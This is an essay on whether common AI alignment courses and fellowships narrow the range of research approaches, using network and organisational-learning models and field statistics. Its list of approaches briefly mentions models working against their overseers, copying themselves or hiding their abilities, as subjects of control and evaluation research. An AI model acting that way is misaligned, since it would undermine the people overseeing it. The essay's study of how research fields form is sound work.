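# Does a common alignment curriculum narrow the range of research approaches?

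## Entry courses in alignment and the worry about narrowing

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to detect and contain systems that do not. Many researchers use the wider label "technical AI safety" for nearly the same work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, defines technical AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world.

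Many newcomers to alignment research start in one of a few similar courses and continue through one of a few similar fellowships. Some researchers worry that this shared start leaves the field pursuing fewer ideas than it should. No known study isolates the effect of an alignment course on the range of research that follows, so the evidence is indirect and comes from formal models, experiments on groups, the record of other disciplines, and figures from the alignment field.

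### The main approaches

An approach is a line of research with its own assumptions and methods. Alignment has many, and researchers disagree about which of them could work. The main ones are:

- Researchers on training methods adjust a model's behaviour by rewarding the answers that people, or other models, prefer.
- Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, for instance by finding the pattern of activity that corresponds to deception.
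- In AI control, researchers assume that a model may be working against its overseers, and they design monitoring and restrictions under which it can still do useful work.
- Evaluations, or "evals", are tests of what a model can do and tends to do, including dangerous things such as copying itself or hiding its abilities.
- Scalable oversight covers ways to supervise a model whose work people cannot check directly, for example by having two models argue opposite sides before a judge.
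- Builders of model organisms give a model a known flaw on purpose, so that they can study how such flaws arise.
- Work on guaranteed safety aims at AI outputs that come with a proof that they meet a formal specification.
- Multi-agent researchers study how several AI systems behave together, often with the tools of game theory.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents and goals are, not tied to present AI systems.

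Other people would divide the list differently. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, groups agent foundations with formal verification, while *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* has a separate division for theory. The review also roughly shows how unevenly people spread their effort. It lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, an interpretability technique that splits a model's activity into separately readable features, compared with 22 on control, 10 on agent foundations and 6 on debate.

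Those counts may be unreliable, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. The review is therefore most likely to miss early-stage ideas, which a narrowing field would probably also lose first. Someone from the company AE Studio pointed out in a comment on the review that the titles of the three outputs listed for the company's programme matched no real papers.

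### The route into the field

As of late 2026, the usual route runs from an introductory course to a skills course, then a fellowship, then a job or grant.

BlueDot Impact, the largest provider of introductory courses, grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Its *Technical AI Safety* course is free and online, and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Participants read set material and discuss it in small groups with a facilitator. The organisation calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field". According to its *About us* page, the first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants, and more than 10,000 people have taken its courses in total. That total includes courses on AI governance and biosecurity, so fewer people have studied technical alignment.

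Newcomers can also start in a university reading group. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) meets weekly in small groups for eight weeks and assigns no work outside the meetings. Its syllabus and BlueDot Impact's both cover control, scalable oversight, interpretability and evals. Kairos, which funds such groups and finds mentors for their organisers, now supports over 100 organisers a semester, up from 15. A common curriculum is a reading list or course that most newcomers to a field go through in much the same form. Alignment seems to have something close to one, although we can't tell from attendance totals what proportion of working researchers took it.

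The next stage is practical training. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week programme in London with a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evals, plus an optional week of basics and a week of projects. For its May and June 2026 round, 571 people applied, 27 started and 26 finished. ARENA scheduled another round for October and November. ML4Good runs shorter camps for about 20 people. It looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course, so the same person may well go through several of these programmes. Kairos also runs SPAR, which matches beginners with research mentors. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people.

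The best-known fellowship is MATS, in Berkeley and London, where fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project under a mentor. Its summer 2022 cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. For summer 2026 it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and it has since moved to three cohorts a year. In its call for the winter 2027 cohort, MATS counted 631 alumni and reported that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, for four months each.

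Together, these programmes are large relative to the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) describes fellowships as apparently the default way in for researchers and gives an expected total of 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the whole technical workforce at about 600 full-time equivalents, with another 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. The technical estimate is based on team pages, LinkedIn and intuition, and is probably low. One commenter inferred from past revisions that the true number could be 50 to 100% higher. Even if it were double, the fellows graduating in 2026 would outnumber the technical researchers of 2025. If most of them stay, their research habits will soon predominate in the field.

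After a fellowship, people look for a job or for money to continue. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company full time. BlueDot Impact has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who change careers or start projects. Not everyone takes the stages in order. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer round had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Some researchers enter the field from a doctorate without going through any of these stages.

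### The worry, and a reason to doubt it

People who start with the same readings may adopt the same assumptions and then make the same mistakes. Mistakes that people share because their beliefs have a common source are called correlated errors. If ten researchers formed their views independently, some would probably avoid a given mistake and could correct the others, but if all ten learned it from one syllabus, nobody in the group would notice it.

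But a course can also bring in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, perhaps because they had no contacts in it, didn't know where to start, or never got round to the reading. One participant in ARENA wrote that its main benefit was less the speed of learning than the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen".

An approach can gain researchers while its share of the field shrinks. Suppose 10 of a field's 100 researchers work on agent foundations. If the field grows to 1,000 people and 20 of them work on agent foundations, the number of people has doubled but the share has fallen from 10% to 2%. Someone who worries about narrowing will point to the smaller share, while a defender of the courses will point to the larger number of researchers.

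### Selection, teaching and demand

Even where a field has narrowed, its courses may not be the reason. Selection, teaching and demand can each produce the same result.

ARENA selects participants by how likely they are to pursue AI safety and by their technical aptitude, especially in Python. It advertises in fairly narrow channels to reach people who already know something about the field. A philosopher who cannot program might not be admitted. Selection differs between programmes, however. MATS gives technical assessments to applicants for its Empirical track, while applicants for its Theory track who pass the first stage go straight to choosing a mentor's stream. In summer 2026, one agent foundations stream at MATS judged applicants by philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill.

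Teaching can narrow the research approaches of people already admitted to a course. A syllabus gives them a vocabulary, a set of problems and some examples of good work, and a participant who arrived undecided, or with an odd idea of their own, may leave preferring something on the reading list. Course organisers could counter this by rewriting the syllabus, but that would do little about any narrowing caused by admission tests or hiring.

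Demand means which work attracts funding and jobs. At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects in line with the company's research priorities, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. At MATS, the process varies by mentor. A cybersecurity stream assigned the project's direction, while the agent foundations mentor planned to choose a topic with each fellow by the second week. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* calls fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu", because they show where senior people have chosen to train the next researchers. Demand and selection can also operate in one step, as when MATS mentors rank the applicants to their own streams, which means nobody is admitted to work on an approach that has no mentor.

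Suppose the share of newcomers who go into agent foundations falls from 10% to 4% over five years. Admission tests may have screened out the people who wanted to do it, they may have changed their minds during the course, or employers may have stopped hiring for it. Finding out which would require following the same people and recording which approach they favoured when they applied, on the first day of the course and on the last day, and then what work they took. A difference between the preferences of all applicants and those admitted would point to selection. A change during the course would point to teaching, and a gap between final preferences and actual jobs would point to demand.

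Such a record would still leave room for error. A student who knows that nobody hires in agent foundations may never apply, or may claim an interest in interpretability when applying, and an effect of hiring demand would then look like an effect of selection. Preferences may also shift during a course for reasons outside the syllabus, such as a striking new result or a conversation over lunch.

In alignment, one research approach has already lost much of its workforce without a course causing it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, under agent foundations with 10 full-time staff until 2024, and under advocacy from then on. The other agent foundations organisations have 8 staff between them. By these rough estimates, agent foundations lost more than half of its listed workforce when MIRI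 changed its focus.

### Measuring the spread of approaches

A field can have diversity of practice, meaning that its researchers work on different approaches, without diversity of belief, meaning that they hold different opinions. For example, researchers who agree on which approach looks best may still divide the work so that someone tries the others. The reverse can also happen, as when people with quite different opinions all work on interpretability because those were the projects on offer.

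Approaches that are counted as separate can also share errors. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* describes a small agenda, "High-Actuation Spaces", whose proponents object that interpretability and much other alignment work assume AI will keep running on the same kind of computation as today. If they are right, a change in hardware could make several approaches fail together.

For diversity of practice there is a simple measure, the effective number of approaches. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

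N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here p₁ is the share of researchers in the first approach, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. When k approaches have equal shares, N equals k. If a field has three approaches with shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent, the squares are 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.375, and N is 1/0.375, or 2.67. The field is about as concentrated as one with 2.67 approaches of equal size. The sum, 0.375, is also the chance that two researchers picked at random work on the same approach, if the same person can be picked twice.

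The measure has two weaknesses that matter for alignment. First, N depends on how the analyst defines the categories. Merging the two smaller approaches in the example lowers N to 2, and splitting the large one into equal halves raises it to 4, even though no researcher has changed approach. Comparisons over time therefore need a fixed set of categories. Second, N hardly responds to very small approaches. With shares of 50, 25, 24 and 1 percent, N is 2.70. If the last group joins the third, N falls only to 2.67, although the field has lost an approach. Critics may fear exactly this kind of loss, since a heterodox direction, which few researchers pursue and most think unpromising or have not considered, will usually have a share of about 1 percent. A count of the approaches that anyone still works on is a useful addition to N.

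A fall in N can be good, because some approaches are mistaken and researchers should leave them once the field learns this. In the favourable pattern, called transient diversity, researchers pursue a range of approaches long enough to test them and then come to agree. Narrowing is premature when researchers abandon an approach before anyone has tested it well enough to judge. If the shares in the example moved from 50, 25 and 25 percent to 80, 10 and 10, N would drop from 2.67 to 1.52, whether researchers had moved because of what they learned or only because of where the jobs were.

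Some interpretability researchers, for example, have moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability, which applies lighter tools to specific safety problems. Neel Nanda, who leads such work at Google DeepMind, tells prospective MATS fellows that he picks the problems people can tractably study on today's models. This shift is ordinary progress if complete reverse-engineering was tested fairly and fell short. But if people left mainly because lighter projects fit better into a twelve-week fellowship, the older programme may still have been worth pursuing, and it will take longer to find out with fewer researchers working on it.

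## Network models of researchers who share results

Modellers use simulated researchers to study whether a field drops an approach too early, because a real field can't be rerun with different people. In an epistemic network, each researcher is a point, and linked researchers see each other's results. The modeller decides in advance which method is better, runs the simulation repeatedly, and counts how often the group settles on that method.

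### A known method and an uncertain one

Most of these models descend from one by two economists. Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, studied people who don't know the payoffs of their options and learn from their own experience and their neighbours'. In the simplest version there are two methods. The known method succeeds half the time, and everyone is aware of that. The uncertain method succeeds either somewhat more often or somewhat less often, and nobody knows which. Suppose that it is in fact better. Each round then goes as follows:

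1. Every researcher has a belief, a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that the uncertain method is better.
2. Researchers whose belief is above 0.5 try the uncertain method, and the others use the known one.
3. Everyone sees their own results and those of their neighbours.
4. Everyone updates their belief on these results by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

These researchers never try a method they think is worse just to learn about it. They draw conclusions from results, but not from which methods their neighbours choose. Work on the known method reveals nothing about the uncertain one, so once everyone has left the uncertain method, no new evidence about it arrives and nobody ever has a reason to go back.

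Bala and Goyal proved that everyone in a connected network, where a chain of links joins any two people, gets the same payoff in the long run. So if one method is better, the whole group ends up using the same method, which may be the wrong one.

Bala and Goyal's 1996 working paper, *Learning from Neighbors*, gives an example in which even an infinite population abandons the better method. The people stand in a line, and each sees the results of the person on either side and of the same five people, the "royal family". At the start everyone mildly favours the uncertain method, which is in fact the better one, so everyone tries it. If all five members of the royal family happen to fail, each person in the line sees five failures and at most three local successes, their own and their two neighbours'. As long as nobody was too confident to begin with, the surplus of at least two failures pushes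 every belief below 0.5, and everyone abandons the method in the second round.

If the uncertain method succeeds 60 percent of the time when it is the better one and 40 percent when it is the worse one, the example works for any starting beliefs between 0.5 and about 0.69. When the method is better, the chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If all five do fail, even infinitely many successes elsewhere in the line make no difference, because nobody sees enough of them.

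Without the royal family, the same population always finds the better method. Bala and Goyal also attribute the failure to the starting beliefs, which are so similar that a little bad news sways everyone. If the beliefs are spread widely enough, with some people close to certain that the uncertain method is better, the population learns the truth despite the royal family. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) showed that a royal family can also block learning among people who have foresight and act strategically.

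### Four researchers and two unlucky results

The philosopher Kevin Zollman brought the model into the study of science. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, begins with four medical researchers who must choose between an old, well-understood treatment and a new one that is in fact better. Their beliefs that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only C and D try it, and both get slightly discouraging results. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The four then meet and share everything. For someone with starting belief p, Bayes' rule gives

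new belief = p × 0.4² / (p × 0.4² + (1 − p) × 0.6²)

| Researcher | Belief before | Treatment tried | Belief after both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | old | 0.1796 |
| B | 0.49 | old | 0.2992 |
| C | 0.51 | new | 0.3163 |
| D | 0.66 | new | 0.4632 |

Every belief is now below 0.5, so nobody tries the new treatment again, even though none of the four made a reasoning error. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

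If D had seen only her own result, her belief would have fallen to 0.564 (the paper gives 0.5621, apparently a slip) and she would have carried on. This would have happened if the four had sat in a ring in the order A, C, B, D, because C and D would not have been neighbours. C would still have given up, at 0.41, but D would have run another trial. She would then have had a 40 percent chance of another bad result, which would have made her give up too. Otherwise, she would have needed three more good results than bad ones before B, who had seen both failures, switched to the better treatment. In the ring, the better treatment is therefore tested a little longer, but the recovery is slow.

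### Speed against reliability

Zollman then simulated small groups with random starting beliefs in three kinds of network. In a cycle, each researcher sees only the two people next to them. A wheel is a cycle with one researcher in the middle whom everyone sees. In a complete graph, everyone sees everyone. He ended a run when the whole group had abandoned the better method, or when everyone was more than 99.99 percent sure that it was better.

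Over 10,000 runs at each size, researchers in the cycle found the better method most often and those in the complete graph least often. In a later rerun with ten researchers, the success rate was about 97 percent for the cycle and about 89 percent for the complete graph. But the complete graph was much faster when it succeeded. The wheel fell between the two in both success rate and speed.

To test whether the influential person at the center explained the wheel's poor result, Zollman simulated every possible network of three to six people. In the six-person networks, density (the share of possible links that exist) best predicted success, and lower density was better. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group, while the five fastest had all or nearly all possible links.

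Unlucky results discourage more people when everyone sees them. After disappointing results, about four times as many people switched methods in a complete six-person network, where everyone sees everyone else's results, as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still using the better method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later. In a sparse network, some people miss the disappointing results and keep testing, but good results also take longer to reach everyone.

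All these runs assume that the new method is better. When it is worse, researchers in every network eventually give it up, but those in sparse networks take longer. A field that protects its unpopular approaches this way will also spend more time on the bad ones.

### Stubborn researchers and the ulcer case

A group can also avoid changing its mind all at once if its members are hard to persuade. In a 2010 sequel, Zollman gave each researcher a starting belief as firm as if they had already run a certain number of trials. When that number was small, the cycle again did best. When it was in the thousands, the order reversed and the complete graph was the most reliable of the three. With beliefs that firm, no researcher dropped a method after one bad round, but the shared data still persuaded them eventually.

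However, stubborn researchers in a sparse network did badly. Many of these groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure. Diversity helped only if it was temporary. Sparse links and stubbornness each produced that kind of diversity, but together they made disagreement last too long.

Zollman's real-world example was peptic ulcer disease. From 1875, doctors had two explanations for ulcers, bacteria and excess acid, and both had support for decades. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. According to Zollman, Palmer's paper was so convincing that nearly everyone abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, could not get his results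 published and was eventually fined. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they cause most ulcers. Zollman estimated that Palmer's result led to about 30 years of inferior treatment. He suggested that medicine would have done better if fewer people had read Palmer, or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe him.

Philosophers who later searched the ulcer literature by computer concluded that the ulcer case does not illustrate harm from too much communication. They also doubted that clear examples of such harm are easy to find anywhere in the history of science. If they are right, the model loses its best-known historical support, although its logic is unaffected.

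### How hard the problem has to be

In Zollman's simulations, the known method succeeds with probability 0.5 and the better one with probability 0.501. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a much wider range of settings. They found that the cycle's advantage in reliability over the complete graph, which they named the Zollman effect, depends heavily on that tiny difference. With 10 researchers who each run 1,000 trials a round, the effect is under 2 percentage points when the better method succeeds with probability 0.51, and it disappears by 0.525.

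If the better method's true success rate is 0.501, a researcher who runs 1,000 trials will see fewer than 500 successes about 46 percent of the time, which makes the better method look worse than the known one. This happens about 25 percent of the time at 0.51 and about 5 percent at 0.525. At that point researchers produce little misleading evidence, so a sparse network has little to keep from spreading.

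Larger groups also benefit less from limited communication, because more people are collecting data. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 percent of runs, in about 20 rounds on average. The cycle found it in 100 percent of runs but took about 1,977 rounds, almost a hundred times as long.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse links help only when learning is hard, which in this model means that the two methods are nearly equal, the group is small, or each round yields little data. They never saw the effect reverse, but it was absent in most of the settings they tried. Since nobody knows which settings match a real field, they think the result should worry us less than it did. They also find it odd to advise people to share less when good data are scarce. Researchers could see all the results and still avoid a hasty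 choice if some kept testing the less promising method, or if the field demanded more data before rejecting a method. But they regard the need for transient diversity as robust, since it holds in all the models they discuss.

### Exploration and conformity

The researchers in Zollman's model always choose the method they think best, and the Zollman effect depends on this too. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman 2016) drops this assumption. Its simulated scientists normally pick the method with the best record so far, but with a small probability ε they try the other one. The safe method always yields 0. The risky one yields more on average, but its results vary so much that it often looks worse.

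When Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model with eight researchers, the cycle did better at ε = 0.05 and the complete network did better at ε = 0.35. If people explore enough on their own, someone is always producing new evidence about both methods, so the group can share everything without getting stuck. The differences between the networks shrank when the risky method was more clearly better.

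Scientists left to choose their own methods may explore too little, because each would prefer that someone else spend time on the method that looks worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve results. This suggests that a common curriculum does less harm if some graduates test approaches that the reading made look unpromising.

Graduates may hesitate to do that for social reasons. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, gave simulated researchers a wish to act like their neighbours. The value a researcher sees in method A is

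u(A) = k(a − b) + expected success rate of A

where a is the number of neighbours who used A in the last round, b is the number who used B, and k is the strength of the wish to conform. Take a researcher with five neighbours, four on A and one on B, and let k be 0.1. Conformity adds 0.3 to A and subtracts 0.3 from B. Even if she knows that B succeeds 55 percent of the time and A only 50 percent, A comes out at 0.8 and B at 0.25, so she uses A.

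In groups of ten with randomly drawn links and those success rates, the whole group ended up using the better method in 96 percent of runs when k was close to zero, but in only 55 percent when k was 0.1. Groups with more methods to choose from did worse. When k was 0.5, they settled on the best of three methods in 34 percent of runs and the best of five in 19 percent, about what they would get by picking at random. Without conformity, they still found the best of five in more than 88 percent of runs.

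Some of these groups used the worse method even though their members privately knew the other was better. The same could happen in alignment if newcomers still doubt the standard approaches but choose projects that their mentors and peers will recognise. Researchers would then differ in what they believe but not in how they work. Conformity did less damage when one method was much better, since even members who wanted to fit in would then switch to it.

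### What people pass on

Researchers in all of these models share results, but a course also passes on verdicts about whole approaches, and the effect of communication depends on what people communicate. Assaad (2025), in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, compared several kinds of communication in one simulation. Ten researchers collected evidence about a true hypothesis for 100 rounds. In parallel versions of each run, they shared their raw evidence, averaged their beliefs with their neighbours', announced only whether they believed the hypothesis, or kept silent.

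In Assaad's model, groups that shared evidence or averaged their beliefs generally did better than groups that did not communicate, while groups that only announced their conclusions generally did worse. The simulated researchers count each announcement as new evidence, although it may only repeat what they have already heard. They also keep collecting evidence whatever they believe, so they cannot fall into the trap Zollman describes, in which researchers abandon a method and never hear of it again. The lesson for a course is that a reading list is safer if it includes the experiments that went badly for an approach than if it only states that the approach failed.

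Verdicts can still be useful. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates researchers who hold two rival theories at once and give each a weight for how far they favour it. The theories are simplified versions of two historical accounts of burning, one in which a substance called phlogiston escapes and one in which oxygen enters. Half of the group measured gas uptake and half measured the change in mass, which is the evidence that favours oxygen. Everyone began with equal confidence in the two theories. When the two halves told each other only what each theory predicts, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both halves came to favour oxygen, because the mass observers' verdict gave the gas observers information they lacked. A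 course's verdicts can likewise inform newcomers who have no time to repeat ten years of work, provided that those verdicts rest on good evidence.

In another model, the benefits of communication outweigh the risks. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) simulates scientists who exchange arguments and, when someone attacks their theory, look for a defence before they consider abandoning it. Although reading other people's arguments takes research time, more sharing made groups faster or left them no worse off. Groups of like-minded scientists who shared nothing with other groups did worst. However, Borg and colleagues used an easier standard of success than Zollman. They counted a group as successful if no other theory had more scientists working on it than the best one.

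*The Weight of Teamwork* (2026) used language models instead of simulated researchers and had them search for scientific laws, alone or in teams. Five agents working independently produced a median of 8.5 distinct forms of equation per problem. The median fell to 7 when all five communicated with each other, 5 when they communicated through a central agent, and 2 when they sat in a ring. Communication therefore went with less diversity, but the sparse ring had the least, contrary to what Zollman's model suggests. Across 100 problems, a loss of diversity did not reliably predict a loss of quality. The correlation was 0.26 for the central agent and close to zero for the other two arrangements. The researchers ran this analysis after the main experiment and concluded that their data do not support lost diversity as the explanation for lost quality. Variety may be less valuable in this task than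 in a field where it takes years to learn whether an idea works, because equations can be checked quickly against data.

Zollman no longer offers a general answer about whether more connections are good or bad. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, Zollman (2025) writes that the answer depends on the learning problem. Some philosophers still defend separation in particular cases. In *A Social Defense of Strategic Epistemic Isolation*, Willis (2026) argues from these models that a whole community can benefit, under specific conditions, when some members choose to isolate themselves.

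### Where a course enters the model

A common curriculum influences the beliefs people start with, and which results all of them have seen, more than it influences how densely they are connected. The debate about sparse and dense networks therefore applies to it only partly. A course does create some links, because participants meet each other and perhaps a future mentor, but much alignment research is openly available online, and a newcomer could read it without taking a course.

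A paper on every syllabus is like the royal family in Bala and Goyal's model, whose results everyone sees. If the paper reports a failure that was partly bad luck, the whole cohort starts out discouraged, while a success elsewhere may reach only a few readers. The paper differs from a royal family in that it stays the same until someone replaces it, whereas a royal family produces new results every round. An old unlucky result could therefore go on discouraging newcomers after the researchers who produced it have moved on.

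By changing starting beliefs, a course can either help or hurt a new approach, as Zollman's four researchers illustrate. Their average belief in the new treatment is 0.4975. If a course brought all four to that average, nobody would be above 0.5, so nobody would try the new treatment, even though it is better. In the original group, C and D did try it. But if the course made a good case for the new treatment and brought all four to 0.7, they would all try it and would abandon it after the first round only if every result was bad. The chance of that is 2.6 percent, compared with a 16 percent chance that the original group would abandon it. So a syllabus that presents an unorthodox research direction well could protect it better than a diverse group of people who have barely heard of it.

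Firm beliefs help only if researchers hold different ones. In Zollman's model, stubborn researchers preserved diversity because their starting beliefs were random, so each method had some firm supporters. A course that made everyone equally sure that agent foundations is hopeless would make researchers stubborn without preserving diversity. Other models, such as James March's model of learning in organisations, are needed to study how beliefs converge when many people learn from one source, and what happens if that source is wrong.

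### Alignment as a hard case

If the Zollman effect matters only when learning is hard, alignment is a fairly good candidate for it. Researchers want to know which approaches will work on AI systems more capable than today's, and most experiments on current systems give only indirect evidence about that. In the network model, this corresponds to getting little data in each round. It is less clear whether the field is small enough for the effect to matter. The whole field has at least several hundred technical researchers, more than any group in these simulations, which should make it less susceptible. But an unorthodox direction may have fewer than ten people, and if its results come only from them, evidence about it arrives as slowly as in a very small group.

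Nobody knows how much better the best approach is than the standard ones. If the difference is large, even modest evidence should reveal it eventually, as long as somebody is still collecting it. Abandoning an approach is also less permanent in practice than in the model. A person outside the field can return to it, as Warren and Marshall did with the bacterial theory of ulcers, and a new type of AI system may give researchers reasons to reconsider it.

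Other assumptions fit alignment poorly. The model includes a known method whose success rate everyone agrees on, but alignment has no such method, since interpretability and control are uncertain too. Alignment approaches are also not strict alternatives, because a safe system might need several at once. Simulated researchers can switch methods immediately, while someone trained to run experiments on language models would need years to become good at agent foundations. Slow switching should make the field less likely to abandon an approach after one bad result, but also slower to rebuild an approach it has abandoned.

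Zollman thought a dense network is better when speed matters a great deal or when people's first guesses are probably close to the truth, and a sparse one is better when accuracy matters most. Alignment researchers who expect dangerous systems to arrive soon need both. If one round is one fellowship project and there are four a year, the complete network of 100 researchers would take about five years to settle on the better method, and the cycle would take almost 500 years. The length of a round is an assumption, so only the ratio means much, but a field with a deadline could not accept such a delay for a gain of less than one percentage point. It would do better to share results widely and make sure a few people keep working on the approaches everyone else has left.

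These averages probably exaggerate the harm done by disagreement, however, because they measure the time until the whole group is convinced. A field with a deadline only needs enough skilled people on the right approach by then, and a divided community may have them long before everyone agrees.

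## Models of newcomers who learn from one shared source

Researchers in Zollman's network models learn from one another's results. People who enter a field through a course learn first from a common source, and whoever maintains that source may later learn from them. March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) models this two-way exchange between an organisation and its recruits. Of the models in this literature, March's comes closest to describing a field with a common curriculum.

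### March's model

The organisation faces a set of yes-or-no questions about the world, each with a correct answer that does not depend on what anyone believes. On each question, a member can believe yes, believe no or have no opinion. The organisation also has a code, March's term for its official beliefs, such as those in its rules and training. The code starts blank and members start with random opinions, so on average they are right on a third of the questions, wrong on a third and have no opinion on the rest.

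Two things then happen in every period:

1. Members learn from the code. Wherever the code has an answer that differs from a member's opinion, the member adopts the code's answer with probability p₁, the socialization rate.
2. The organisation revises the code. It finds the members who have more correct answers than the code and takes their majority opinion on each question. If that majority disagrees with the code, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. Here k is the number of people in this better-informed group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree, and p₂ sets how readily the code changes.

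In March's model, nobody checks beliefs against the world. Knowledge grows only because the code is updated with the opinions of better-informed members and everyone else learns from the code, including its mistakes. March used 30 questions and 50 members, and ran each setting 80 times.

A smaller case shows how a round works. Suppose there are four members and four questions, and the correct answer to every question is yes. After a few periods the opinions are as follows:

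| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Ben | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| Carl | no | no | none | yes | 1 |
| Dina | no | none | no | no | 0 |

Only Ana and Ben have more right answers than the code. They agree on question 2, so k is 2, and if p₂ is 0.5, the code has a 75 percent chance of switching to the right answer. On question 3 their answers cancel out, so the code stays wrong.

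Meanwhile, all four members learn from the code. If the socialization rate is 0.9, Dina's expected number of correct answers rises from 0 to 1.8 in one round, compared with 0.2 if the rate is 0.1. But Ana is the only person with the right answer to question 3, and at the higher rate she has a 90 percent chance of giving it up. If she does, nobody in the organisation has that answer, and later rounds cannot recover it.

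At the lower rate, Ana will probably keep her answer for some time, and she may learn the right answer to question 4 from the code. If the code has corrected question 2 by then and Ana has kept her other answers, she has four right answers and the code has three. She is then the only member ahead of the code, so it has a 50 percent chance each round of adopting her answer to question 3.

### Fast and slow learners

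In March's simulations, the members and the code always ended up with identical answers, some of them wrong. When members learned from the code faster, they reached that point sooner but with fewer correct answers. Results were best by far when members learned slowly and the code changed quickly. When members learned quickly, a code that changed more slowly gave better results.

An organisation can improve its code only by learning from people who disagree with it and are right, but socialisation removes correct and mistaken disagreement alike. Members who learn the code quickly gain at first, because it is more accurate than the average member's beliefs, but they also lose the different opinions that could have improved the code.

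March also mixed fast learners (with a rate of 0.9) and slow learners (0.1). For any given average rate, the mixed organisation ended up knowing more than one where everyone learned at the same speed. Slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners knew more until the group reached agreement, so nobody had a personal reason to learn slowly. The same may be true of alignment, where a newcomer who resists the standard views for a few years could be useful to the field and still lose a fellowship place to someone who absorbed them in six weeks.

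Recruits can also supply new opinions. March let members leave at random and replaced them with people with random opinions. Moderate turnover improved the code if socialization was fast, but turnover made the code worse if socialization was slow, because people left before the organisation had used its knowledge. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, and they helped only because their opinions were different.

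Turnover mattered most when the correct answers changed over time. March gave each answer a 2 percent chance of flipping in every period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first, then fell to chance, because members who all agreed couldn't notice that the answers had changed. With 10 percent turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate. Alignment may be similar, because a finding about one generation of AI models may not hold for the next.

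March also warned that turnover is much less useful if the recruits' opinions are already close to the code. This applies to the route into alignment, because a camp such as ML4Good, which looks for applicants who have taken an introductory course, is likely to get such recruits.

### Later tests of the model

Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the model from March's description, ran each setting 10,000 times, and got the same pattern. They later saw March's program and found steps that his article does not mention, but leaving these out changed the numbers only slightly.

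They also found that the result reverses when enough of the newcomers' opinions are wrong. March's newcomers are as likely to be right as wrong. Once Chanda and colleagues had replaced about 10 percent of these opinions with wrong ones, so that roughly 30 percent were right and 40 percent wrong, organisations made up mostly of fast learners began to do better than those made up mostly of slow learners. The code in these organisations fills up with errors almost immediately, and slow learners lose more of what they knew because they spend longer disagreeing with it. Even the fast learners did poorly, though. With 15 percent of opinions replaced, final knowledge stayed below 40 percent, compared with more than 70 percent in March's version.

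The case for slow teaching depends on newcomers not sharing misconceptions. If most people arrive in alignment with the same wrong idea of how AI systems work, their disagreement with the course is less useful. A real course has an advantage here because experts write its first edition, whereas March's code starts out blank.

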